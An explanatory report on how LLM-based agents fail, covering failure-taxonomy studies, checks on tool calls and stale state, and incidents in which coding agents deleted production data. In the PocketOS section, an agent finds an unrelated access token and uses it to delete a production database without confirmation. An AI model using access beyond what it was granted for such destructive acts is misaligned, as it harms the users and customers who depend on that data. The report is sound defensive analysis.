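In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested personal assistants on 40 tasks involving email, calendars, reminders, notes and files. A program checked whether each application ended up in the right state. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted each task once, with their reasoning modes switched off where possible. A run could receive several failure labels.

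| Type of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Tool failure | 95.4% |
| Invalid format | 75.0% |
| Failure to reconcile conflicting or misleading information | 69.7% |
| Failure to verify | 59.2% |
| Missing information | 52.6% |
| Incomplete execution | 49.3% |
| Spurious output | 44.1% |

The percentages add up to 445%, so the average failed run had between four and five labels. They are consistent with a total of 152 failed runs, but the paper's pass rates for the 11 models imply 181, so some failed runs seem to be missing from the analysis.

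The figure for tool failure is high largely because the study defines it as any missing, incomplete or misdirected change to an application such as the calendar. Most of the tasks consist of changing applications, so almost any mistake will produce a tool failure. Suppose an assistant converts a conference deadline to the wrong time zone and enters it in the calendar. The call works but the entry is wrong, so the run has a tool failure by this definition, even though the error began in a calculation.

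Another experiment in the same paper suggests that changing the applications was seldom the main difficulty. Liang and colleagues rewrote the tasks so that the assistant only had to describe the changes in text. If problems with the tools had caused most of the failures, scores should have risen sharply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rose from 59.8 to 66.7 out of 100 and Qwen3.5-Plus's from 59.7 to 64.6, so they recovered only about a sixth and an eighth of the points they had lost. Two models provide only a rough guide, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that tools cause 95% of failures.

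*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. The researchers examined 142 failed runs from five benchmarks, using GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. They divided each task into subtasks and labelled only the first one that failed. For example, if a customer wants to change to the cheapest flight, the agent has to retrieve her profile, find her reservation, find the cheapest alternative and change the booking. They split the last step into judging whether the airline's rules allow the change and making it. They did not count errors that the agent corrected and that did not affect the result, such as a malformed call followed by a good one.

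The two rules can rank the same stages in opposite orders. Suppose a shop examines 100 failed refunds. In 40, the agent misread the request, which led to a wrong payment and a wrong confirmation. In 35, it understood the request but put the wrong amount in the payment call and sent a wrong confirmation. In the other 25, it paid correctly but misstated the amount to the customer.

| Stage | First error in the run | Any error in the run |
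|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | 40 | 40 |
| Making the payment call | 35 | 75 |
| Writing the confirmation | 25 | 100 |

Reading the request is the worst stage when counting only first errors and the best when counting all errors. Bug reports could give a third ranking. If all 35 wrong payments came from one mislabelled field, a developer might file a single report about the payment call and none about anything else.

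### What happens after a repair

The first error is the better guide to where a repair should start, since an agent that pays for the wrong order cannot write a correct confirmation. But counting only first errors leaves out whatever would have gone wrong later. Song and colleagues showed this by changing the tools and rerunning the tasks. The changed tools reported more about what was available, did common calculations for the agent, checked some rules and sometimes carried out the likely next call in advance. The table gives GPT-4.1's first failures before and after these changes, on 30 tasks from each benchmark. Some of the table's counts differ from percentages in the paper's text.

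| First failure | Airline | Retail | Files | Customer records | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed information it needed | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 0 |
| Lost track of its position | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Misused a tool's output | 5 → 2 | 5 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Broke a domain rule | 3 → 3 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Did not follow the user's instructions | 0 → 2 | 0 → 3 | 7 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
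| Ran out of turns or tokens | 2 → 2 | 5 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 5 → 2 | 0 → 4 |
| Total | 12 → 9 | 11 → 5 | 13 → 10 | 6 → 3 | 11 → 5 |

In the medical tasks, a tool returned only part of a patient's records by default, and the agent often did not realise there were more. Once the tool reported the total number of records, all ten failures of this kind disappeared. But the agent now read much more data, and four runs ended because they reached the limit on tokens, the units of text a model processes, so the total number of failures fell by only six. A developer who had multiplied the count of first errors by the value of a successful run would have overestimated the repair's value.

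The researchers designed the changes after studying these tasks, so the table probably overstates how much they help. Across the three models, success rates improved by an average of 11.8% on the tasks the researchers had studied and 7.0% on tasks they had set aside.

Even the first failed subtask may not reveal the cause. The agents made mistakes in simple operations such as comparing prices or averaging times, but when Song and colleagues gave the model only the numbers it needed, it consistently did the same operations correctly. They conclude that irrelevant material in the context distracted it. The error appears when the agent uses a tool's output, but the fix may be to return less text from earlier calls or to do the arithmetic in ordinary code.

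### How the design of an agent moves the failure

The stage with the most failures also depends on how an agent works. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three programs that repair faults in existing software. Agentless always locates the faulty code, writes a repair and tests it, in that order. The other two, OpenHands and a simpler agent from Anthropic, let the model decide what to do next. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so differences between them do not come from the model.

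Of 500 problems, OpenHands solved 53.0%, Agentless 50.8% and the Anthropic agent 49.0%. The researchers then read 150 problems that at least one program had failed to solve. Agentless, the pipeline, tended to fail early because it had looked for the fault in the wrong place. The agents more often got stuck later, repeating repairs and tests without progress. The most common underlying cause was faulty reasoning that led an agent to persist with a bad plan.

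A fixed pipeline cannot get stuck in that way, since it moves on after each stage, but it also has little chance to go back if it has chosen the wrong file. An agent can search again, which probably rescues some runs and makes others long and fruitless. A company that replaced its pipeline with an agent and saw fewer errors in locating faults would be wrong to conclude that the agent was more reliable. Depending on the agent, its success rate is about two points higher or lower than the pipeline's.

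The researchers also tried to reduce the later failures by adding a second agent to review the first one's strategy. The pair solved 24 of 108 problems that OpenHands had failed to solve. The gains were largest in the stage of repeated repair and testing, which fits the diagnosis. However, OpenHands alone might also have solved some of the 108 on a second attempt, so the review may not account for all 24.

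Frameworks differ in a similar way. Among the bugs that Zhang and colleagues collected, the layer that connects to models accounts for the most in AutoGen (42 of 146) but only 6 of 77 in CrewAI. CrewAI organises agents into teams with set roles, and its largest group of bugs, 23, concerns coordination. In SmolAgents, where agents act by writing and running code, the largest group, 24 of 81, concerns tools and code execution. The overall finding that model integration is the weakest layer would mislead a company that uses CrewAI or SmolAgents.

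Building software from scratch produces another pattern. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave agents written requirements for 50 real Python projects and had them write the code. They built three agent designs with the same tools, so that better engineering in one would not distort the comparison. A language model checked the finished code against each requirement three times, and a requirement counted as met only if it passed every time. The best agents met about half of the requirements.

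Agents failed mainly because they left out requirements and did not check their own work well enough. Incorrect code was less important. An omitted requirement produces no failed call or error message, and there may be no step where anything visibly goes wrong, so a count of errors in the trace would miss it. Zeng and colleagues could find these omissions only because they began with a list of what the software should do. The refund agent could fail in the same way if a customer asked for a refund and a change of address and the agent handled only the refund.

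Some failures in multi-agent systems are difficult to assign to one stage. According to Shah and colleagues, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) studies problems in communication between agents, such as loops in which they keep coordinating without finishing, but does not systematically connect those problems to faults in the underlying software. By contrast, Shah and colleagues' own coordination category contains only six faults, mostly technical problems such as responses arriving in the wrong order. Several of the practitioners they surveyed said that it did not cover messages that one agent misunderstands or tasks that agents keep passing back to each other. One said that coordination caused bigger problems than individual tools did.

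### The counts side by side

| Study | What it counted | How it assigned labels | Models | What came out worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 385 faults from 40 open-source projects | Two researchers, with discussion | Not applicable | Dependencies and environment (72 faults) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks | Two researchers working independently | Not applicable | Model integration (25%) |
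| Islam and colleagues | 1,268 posts and pieces of code | Mostly two doctoral students working independently | Not applicable | Agent core (57% on Stack Overflow) |
| Liang and colleagues | Failed runs on 40 personal-assistant tasks | Several labels allowed per run | 11, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Tool failure (95% of failed runs) |
| Song and colleagues | 142 failed runs on five benchmarks | First failed subtask only | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3 | Use of information already gathered (25 of 53 GPT-4.1 failures) |
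| Liu and colleagues | 150 software problems that at least one program failed | Manual reading of the runs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Locating the fault in the pipeline; unproductive loops in the agents |
| Zeng and colleagues | Requirements for 50 software projects | A language model judged each requirement three times | Leading models of the time | Omitted requirements and poor self-checking |

Zhang and colleagues define crashes much as Islam and colleagues do, so their crash figures can be compared directly. Both find that crashes account for roughly half to three fifths of reported bugs, which is good evidence about what people report. The safest comparisons are within a single study that changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Liu and colleagues changed the program's design while keeping the same model and problems, and Song and colleagues changed the tools for the same model and tasks.

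The 3% for tool invocation is the share of reported software faults that fall into a narrow category, while the 95% for tool failure is the share of failed runs in which some application ended up in the wrong state. Because the two figures measure different things, both could be correct for the same agent, and their average would be meaningless.

Failure counts from different periods also need to be compared with care. In the file tasks, agents using GPT-4.1 lost track of their working directory in 23% of their failures, compared with 10% for o3. The most common failure of a model from 2024 or 2025 may be unusual in a current one. Bugs in ordinary code can also disappear with the next release of a framework.

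### Failures need a denominator

Most of these studies count failures without counting how often each stage had the chance to fail. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests. It searches for an order every time and finds the wrong one 20 times. The payment service times out in 30 runs, and the agent mishandles 15 of them. The order search has more failures, but it fails only 2% of the time, while the agent mishandles half of the timeouts. If the payment service timed out more often, mishandled timeouts would soon outnumber failed searches.

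Song and colleagues come closest to providing this information. For each subtask, they calculated how often it occurred and how often it failed when it did. Subtasks that were both common and unreliable included judging whether the airline's rules allowed a change, filtering products in the retail tasks, and finding a patient's vital signs in the medical tasks. These figures are a better guide to what a developer should fix than failure counts alone, but they don't measure how much harm each failure does.

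A shop can collect the same information about its own agent by recording which stages each run reached, where the first error occurred and what went wrong afterwards. It also needs to know which errors set off an alert, which requires checking a random sample of refunds that appeared to succeed. If it examines only complaints and crashes, it will repeat the bias in the bug reports, because customers who are refunded too much, like the one who received $65 for a $40 kettle, are unlikely to complain.

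## Checking tool calls

A developer can't tell what to repair if a wrong refund is recorded only as a "payment call" error. The model may have paid without looking up the order, or found the right order and entered a different number. It may also have made a correct call to a payment service that never paid. Each failure needs its own check, so it helps to examine the parts of a call separately.

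### The six parts of a call

A tool call starts when the model decides to use a tool. The model chooses one and fills in the arguments, the values that the tool requires. The runtime runs the call, matches the result to its request and adds the result to the context, where the model reads it. The table shows how each part could go wrong in the refund agent.

| Part of the call | Typical error | Signal | Check |
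|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to call | The model assumes a 30-day return window | No policy lookup in the trace | Block payment until a lookup has run |
| Choosing the tool | The model issues shop credit instead of a refund | None, unless the tool does not exist | Compare the tool with what the customer asked for |
| Filling the arguments | The model writes a date in the wrong format, or order 5890 instead of 5512 | An error message for the date, none for the order | Schema check for the date; comparison with the customer's message for the order |
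| Running the call | The payment service accepts the refund but never pays it | A normal success message | Postcondition check on the payment record |
| Matching the result | Another customer's order data arrives in this run | None, because the data is genuine | An identifier linking each result to its request |
| Reading the result | The policy says 14 days and the agent tells the customer 30 | The answer disagrees with the result | Compare the two |

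Of these errors, only a badly formatted date or a nonexistent tool would reliably produce an error message.

### Skipped tools and ignored results

A model that never calls a tool can give the same wrong answer as one that calls it and ignores the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has 1,000 tasks designed to tell such failures apart, covering finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each field has 150 tasks that require a tool and 50 that do not.

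In the tasks that require a tool, a mock tool returns a value that contradicts what the model is likely to have memorized. For example, a finance tool might return a share price that differs from any in the model's training data. If the answer contains the tool's value, the model used the result. The control tasks pair the same tools with questions the model should answer without them.

Each model reads the question and may call a tool. If it does, the test program returns the prepared value, and the model writes its answer with further calls disabled. Soni labels a response as skipping if no valid call ran, as ignoring if the model called the tool but did not use the value, and as fabricating if it added details the tool had not returned, such as a filing time. On control tasks, any call counts as needless. A fixed rule and two LLM judges (language models that grade another model's run)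 each assign a label, and the majority label stands.

The table shows results for eight of the 19 models in the main comparison. Needless calls are a percentage of the control tasks, and the other columns are percentages of the tasks that require a tool.

| Model | Correct use | Skipped | Ignored | Fabricated | Needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
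| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8 | 17.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |
| Average of all 19 | 75.0 | 19.3 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 9.5 |

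Skipping accounts for more than three quarters of the failures on average. It is also the easiest failure to detect, because a program can check whether a call ran. The program should use the runtime's record, not the answer, because an answer can cite a call that never happened. One small model that Soni left out of the main comparison made no calls, yet some of its answers cited a tool by name and gave plausible values.

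Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini have almost the same overall score but need different fixes. Forcing a lookup would address nearly all of Qwen's failures. GPT-5.4 Mini ignored tool results about eight times as often as Qwen, so it also needs a check that compares its answer with what the tool returned. A model that always calls tools isn't the solution either, since Llama-3.1-70B called one in 78% of the control tasks and still used tools correctly less often than most models. Needless calls waste time and money, and can do damage if the tool changes something.

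These rates are not estimates for a refund agent. Soni designed the tasks so that what the model learned in training would conflict with what the tool returns, but no model has learned about order 5512 in training. The return policy is closer to Soni's tasks, since a model may well have learned that shops allow 30 days. Each task is also a single exchange with simulated tools, and the models tested do not include the strongest current ones.

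The field seems to matter too. Excluding the two Llama models, the median model ignored results in 12.2% of finance tasks and 0.7% of cybersecurity tasks by the fixed rule alone. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because the rule can count a correct figure as ignored if the model words it differently, and the three graders agreed least on finance.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) found a different weak point when it altered tool descriptions, user requests, tool outputs or the runtime environment in 15,456 test cases across seven models. Altered outputs were the main bottleneck. Soni's simulated tools returned clear, intact values, which probably made reading the results look easier than it is.

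### Results that belong to another request

The shop's agent may handle hundreds of refunds at once, and its runtime may store results so that interrupted runs can resume. If a stored result reaches the wrong run unaltered, it still passes any check of its form. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this misbinding. It cites a production bug report in which one conversation's data contaminated tool calls in another, and a vulnerability in a Model Context Protocol software kit that could send one client's responses to another.

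In their main example, an agent has to cancel order 2941 but receives a genuine status report for order 1837, and it cancels 1837. Such a mistake passes through four stages, and the study measured how often runs reached each one:

- Delivery: the misplaced result becomes visible to the model.
- Wrong action: the model generates a call that is wrong for its own task.
- Acceptance: the software that carries out actions lets the call through.
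- Final-state error: the outside system ends up in the wrong state.

Zhi and colleagues tested eight models in three agent frameworks on seven kinds of work, including email, banking and file sharing, and ran ten trials of each combination. On average, 64.9% of trials ended in a final-state error. The rate ranged from 1.9% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The choice of model explained about 74% of the variation, and the choice of framework less than 1%.

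The experiment was designed to deliver the misplaced result to the model, and did so in nearly every trial. The software accepted nearly every wrong action, so the outcome depended mostly on whether the model detected the mismatch. The 64.9% is the chance of harm once a result has been misplaced. A shop would need its own logs to estimate how often results are misplaced.

An agent has to check that a tool result is current, unused and in sequence, as well as that it concerns the right item. In the file-sharing tests, Qwen3.8-Max made no errors when the result concerned a different file, but it failed every time when the result concerned the right file and was out of date, already used or out of sequence. Warnings help somewhat. Showing GPT-5.5 the age of very old results cut its errors from 100% to 60%, and telling it that someone had revoked the earlier permission cut them to 20%.

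Ordinary code did better. Zhi and colleagues tried three checks, and each eliminated final-state errors without blocking legitimate actions:

- Matching every result to the identifier of a pending request stopped the misplaced result at delivery.
- Giving each result a ticket that could authorise only one change stopped the wrong action at acceptance.
- Recording the version of the object that a result describes, and refusing to act if the object had since changed, also stopped the action at acceptance.

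The tests of these checks covered only GPT-5.5, one framework and two kinds of work. A simpler check that compared object numbers stopped actions on the wrong object but failed to stop duplicates, because a second refund on order 5512 has the right order number. Matching identifiers also fails if the order search itself returns the wrong order, because that result does belong to the request.

### Success reports without an effect

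A payment service may return "success" as soon as it queues a refund. If the program that processes the queue has stopped, the customer never gets her money. tianpan.co's *When Tools Lie*, a practitioner's article with no measurements, describes several variants. An email service may accept a message that the recipient's spam filter then discards. A tool that creates an invoice and emails it may return a single success value even though the email failed. A response marked as successful may also contain an error field that the code around the tool does not pass on.

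All of these pass a schema check. The schema might require a "success" field with the value true or false, and "true" meets that requirement. The value may even be accurate, in that the service did accept the request.

According to the article, asking the model to be more sceptical is the wrong remedy, because the success message is the only evidence it has. This slightly overstates the problem, since a refund agent with a suitable tool could look up the payment. But the models in Soni's test skipped a necessary call in about a fifth of tasks, so it is better to do the check in ordinary code. After each payment call, the code reads the payment record and passes "success" to the model only if the refund is there.

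A check made soon after a refund may miss it, because some databases write to one copy and read from another that lags behind. The agent might then pay the refund again. The check therefore has to distinguish a pending refund from a failed one. Until the money has moved, the agent should tell the customer only that it has requested the refund.

A postcondition check also has to take its expected outcome from the customer's request, not from the agent's tool call. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on the kettle she bought in March, and the agent mistakenly refunds $65 on order 5890. A check based on the call would look for a $65 refund on order 5890 and find it, which would confirm only that the system carried out the wrong instruction.

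### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. The database was on Railway, a cloud hosting service.

Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. During a routine task, the agent encountered mismatched credentials. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for a program, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. The deletion took a single call and nine seconds, and Railway, which hosted the database, did not ask for confirmation. Crane said the backups were also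 deleted because Railway stored them on the same volume. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, he also said that customers lost reservations and that some could not find records for people arriving to collect cars.

Railway confirmed the main technical details of this account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for the company that the request was properly authenticated and that the token had account scope, the widest available. Deletions made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but deletions through its API took effect immediately.

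Another customer had already lost a database because of this gap. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), the customer describes trying to fix a conflict between two volumes on 13 April and deleting the wrong one with the same call. A Railway employee replied in *Postgres volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window covered only the website. The customer does not mention an agent, and a person could easily make the same mistake. An engineering post by Abdelwahab describes a deletion function that deleted immediately if the information needed to schedule a delay was missing; refusing the request would have been safer.

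Crane believed the backups were gone and cited Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. But Abdelwahab writes that the call made them look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Techzine reports that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered, but Railway says the customer has all its data back. Techzine may have been describing the situation before the recovery.

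Other customers could not rely on getting the same help. In *Recover deleted rows from SQLite on Railway Volume*, a customer asked for help with lost rows and was told that Railway does not offer data recovery for actions that users initiate.

The agent's reason for deleting the volume is the least certain detail of the incident. When Crane asked, the model wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, the copy of the system used for testing. This explanation fits the events, but a model can generate a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done. The recorded steps before the call would be better evidence.

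The call would have passed most of the checks described so far. It had the right form and a valid token, and a postcondition check would have confirmed that the volume was gone. The errors were the decision to delete anything and the choice of target. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, as its staff confirmed to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Abdelwahab says Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

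### Files deleted through Windows junctions

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* calls this an allegation and notes that the post is gone. The developer's account is therefore the only source for this case, whereas Railway confirmed the main facts about PocketOS.

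The developer had asked for 11 repairs to software that analyses stock options and told the agent to leave the original files alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, ten went smoothly. For the last one, the agent had to clear out an old test copy and build a new one. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another location on the computer, in this case the live files.

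volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the agent wrote its own deletion script. The script was supposed to avoid symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but it followed the junctions. It deleted the 7,332 files in the test copy, as intended, and then the live ones. It also destroyed the stored contents and history in the project's Git repository, the record of earlier versions, so Git could list thousands of file names but not restore them. As Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out, a repository on the same computer is not an independent backup. Crane described the same weakness in PocketOS's backups.

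The agents' permissions differed, however. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task, while Claude Code was supposed to delete the test folder and named the correct folder. A rule allowing deletions only inside that folder would have worked only if it checked each file's actual location, not just the path in the script. A preview would also have exposed the problem, because the script was about to delete 55,550 files, more than seven times as many as the test copy contained.

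Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a third case, from August 2026. Claude was testing a script that cleaned up temporary files, and the test correctly identified the developer's home folder as dangerous to delete. The cleanup step after the test then deleted the home folder because it reused the test's variable, which still pointed there. The developer recovered most of his data from other records.

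### Malformed calls and misdirected ones

All three agents ran valid commands, and no error message stopped them. Malformed calls are frequent, but they produce visible errors and usually require just one more attempt. Valid calls with the wrong scope are probably much rarer, but they pass the same checks as correct calls and can cause a company to lose its data.

It is unclear how much rarer they are. These deletions became news because the losses were large, and an agent that deletes a file nobody needs attracts no attention. The deletions also went unnoticed only until the damage was done. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the loss, by his own account, and Claude Code told the developer that it had broken something.

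A shop should list the tools that can make payments or delete, send or disclose something, and examine successful calls to those tools as well as rejected ones.

### Limits of permissions and approval

Narrower token permissions are the obvious remedy for the deletion at PocketOS. Railway can restrict a token to one project or to one environment within it, and a token restricted to staging could not have deleted a production volume. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

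Some services do not offer narrow credentials. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, explains that anyone with the connection string for a Prisma Postgres database can read and change all of it, because Prisma cannot make the credential read-only or limit it to certain tables. Even where narrow tokens exist, an agent may find a broader one. Railway's own tool server offers only predefined tools, which Abdelwahab says makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That is true only if the agent has no other access to Railway. The PocketOS agent sent its request directly to Railway's API with a token it had found on disk, so limiting an agent's permissions also means removing every other credential it can reach.

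Checks on tool calls are also limited because they must allow the actions the agent's job requires. A refund agent has to be able to issue refunds, and a cap of $100 would let the $65 mistake through.

Approval prompts, which ask a person to confirm a call before it runs, work only if the person can see the mistake. A request to delete an old test copy would have looked fine to the options developer, but a request to delete 55,550 files, most of them outside the test copy, would not have. People who have to approve every call are likely to stop reading the prompts, so it makes sense to save them for actions that are hard to reverse. A prompt that the agent can answer itself, such as an instruction to type "DELETE", offers no protection.

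A delay like Railway's 48 hours can work even if nobody recognises the danger beforehand, but someone must notice the loss before the delay ends. It also works only for things the service can restore. A shop can't recall a confirmation email, and it may not get back a refund that the customer has already spent. For those calls, the comparison must happen before the call runs and use evidence the model did not write, such as the purchase date in the order record and the month in the customer's message.

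## Checking the state the agent works from

An agent can use the purchase date in the order record to avoid refunding the wrong kettle, but only if its copy of the record is still correct when it issues the refund. Before then, a colleague may change the order, or the runtime may shorten the conversation and drop the date. Shah and colleagues traced 14% of the faults they examined to state management. Such faults are hard to see because every later step can be correct for the state the agent was given.

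### Four places that can disagree

| Place | What it holds in the refund run | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The customer's message and the order as the search returned it | New tool results and model outputs; shortening by the runtime |
| Stored memory | A note from last year that she prefers shop credit | The agent, in this run or another |
| Runtime's records | The step the run has reached and the calls still awaiting a reply | The code that runs the loop |
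| Outside systems | The shop's order database and the payment service | The agent, staff, customers and other programs |

The outside systems determine whether the customer has her money. The other places hold copies and notes, which different code updates at different times. MongoDB's *State & Persistence* (2026), a database vendor's blog post, separates the state of a single run from the memory an agent carries between runs, and says that most teams store and govern the two as one thing. If the refund agent saved "order 5512 has no refund" as a memory, a run next month could start from a statement that was true for only an hour.

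A stale read occurs when a value changes after the agent has read it. The runtime's records can go stale too. In the Cursor forum thread *Agent gets confused when shell tool points at directory it removes*, the company confirms a bug in which the agent's shell still points to a folder that has since been moved or deleted, so the next command fails silently or hangs.

In a lost update, a program saves a whole record from an old copy and erases a change that someone made in the meantime. Cloudflare documents two ways for a step to change an agent's state. The step can replace the whole state or merge in selected fields. If two steps start from the same copy and each replaces the whole state, the second erases the first one's change. Merging keeps both changes unless they affect the same field.

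Two agents that write at the same time create the same problem, and some frameworks raise an error instead of choosing between the values. *Deep Agents*, a thread on LangChain's forum, describes a developer's run that stopped with an error because a field had received more than one value in a single step. The field's value never changed, so there was no real conflict to prevent, but the error at least made the failure visible.

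Long histories cause another kind of disagreement. Letta's *Update Agent* documents a setting that has a separate model summarise an agent's conversation. If a summary turned "the kettle I ordered in March" into "her kettle", the refund agent could no longer tell which of two orders the customer meant. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, a developer describes a coding agent that garbled a file and deleted it, planning to recreate it from memory, but by then its context no longer held enough of the original.

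An agent may also record an action that never took effect. In *Antigravity bug*, a user of Google's coding tool reports that pressing "Accept all" produced a success message even though the tool had written no files. The agent's context then described software that was not on the disk.

### One stale order record

Suppose the shop gives a customer either a refund or a replacement, and a supervisor has to approve each refund.

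| Time | Event | Agent's copy of order 5512 | Shop's record of order 5512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent looks up the order | Delivered | Delivered |
| 10:02 | The agent asks a supervisor to approve a $40 refund | Delivered | Delivered |
| 10:05 | The customer phones, and a clerk sends her a new kettle | Delivered | Replaced |
| 10:20 | The supervisor approves the refund | Delivered | Replaced |
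| 10:21 | The agent pays $40 | Delivered | Replaced |
| 10:22 | The agent saves its copy of the order with a new status | Refunded | Refunded |

The agent found the right order, asked for approval and refunded the right amount. The supervisor had no reason to refuse a request that described the order as delivered. A postcondition check would confirm that order 5512 had received the $40 refund the customer asked for. Someone reading the trace would find no bad step, because the clerk acted outside the run.

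The last step makes the error harder to find because it erases the clerk's "replaced" status, so the agent's copy and the shop's record agree from 10:22 onwards. The shop has lost a kettle and, unless the database keeps a history of changes, no longer has evidence that it sent one.

### Records with missing fields or wrong times

Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, stores each agent as a database record. According to HexDocs' *LettaAPI.Model.AgentState*, the record holds the agent's instructions, tools, memory and model configuration, and the list of messages in its context. It should contain everything needed to recreate the agent. But in issue 1801 in Letta's bug tracker, different steps built the record with different fields.

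Such a mismatch is dangerous because a missing field can look like an empty one. For example, if one step saved the record without the list of tools, a later step could not tell whether the agent had no tools or the code had left them out. Cloudflare's software lets developers add a function that inspects each new state and can reject it before it is stored. Such a function would catch a missing field but accept an outdated one.

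Shah and colleagues give two more examples involving stored memory. CAMEL, an agent framework, mishandled timestamps when it wrote to memory, so the stored history contained inconsistent times. An agent that relied on the newer of two notes might then pick the older one. LaVague, which automates web browsing, gave screenshots file names so long that the operating system could not save them, so a later step would look for a record that was never written.

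### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new one. According to his account, summarised in WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and moved the files to a folder that did not exist. When Gupta could not find the files and asked the agent to undo the move, it searched for them in the same missing folder.

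Gupta says the files were lost because the Windows "move" command renames a file if the destination does not exist, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it until only the last remained. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* (2025) repeats this explanation, but the explanation is less certain than the coverage suggests. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool works and had produced the analysis with the help of AI. One commenter replied that Windows refuses to move several files to a single missing destination. Another pointed out that repeated overwriting should have left a file with the new folder's name, and that the output showed none. A third thought that the folder did exist and that the agent later looked for it in the wrong place.

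According to Slashdot, the agent wrote afterwards that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently", but this is a guess and doesn't establish what happened. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* notes that Gupta's post on GitHub has since been deleted. Whichever explanation is right, the agent was wrong about what was on the disk. A single command to list the new folder before moving anything would have shown whether it existed.

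A user of Cursor describes a similar loss in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The agent wrote a renaming script that relied on a feature of the bash shell, but the user's Mac ran zsh. The script gave about 883 photographs the same name, and only one survived. The user wanted the agent to count the files before and after, but the second count would only have confirmed the loss unless the agent had first tried the script on a copy or a few files. A better check would have been to generate the new names and confirm that they were all different before renaming anything.

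### A production database used as scratch space

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a case dated 28 July 2026 in which a developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it repair the database's structure without supervision. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database structure through migrations, files that each describe one change. One Prisma command replays all the migrations in a disposable "shadow" database to work out what structure the real one should have. The agent gave this command the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

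*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for Prisma, explains that the tool wiped the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking, because nobody was supposed to keep anything in it. All 22 tables were deleted. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, adds that the losses included almost 130 entries about software tools, as well as users and reviews. The agent reported the damage within minutes, and the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

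The migrations folder was a second false record in this case. It was out of date and had never included the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two tables disappeared completely when Prisma started to rebuild the tables from it. Even in a real scratch database, the command would have produced tables that didn't match the live database.

The details come from the developer's own Reddit post, but the mistake is plausible, and people make it too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi describes running the same command with a production address and losing every table, and mentions no agent. Prisma's documentation warned against using one address for both the main and the shadow database. A program could enforce this by comparing the two addresses, but azarapersi's command had only one database address among its arguments, so there was nothing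 to compare it with.

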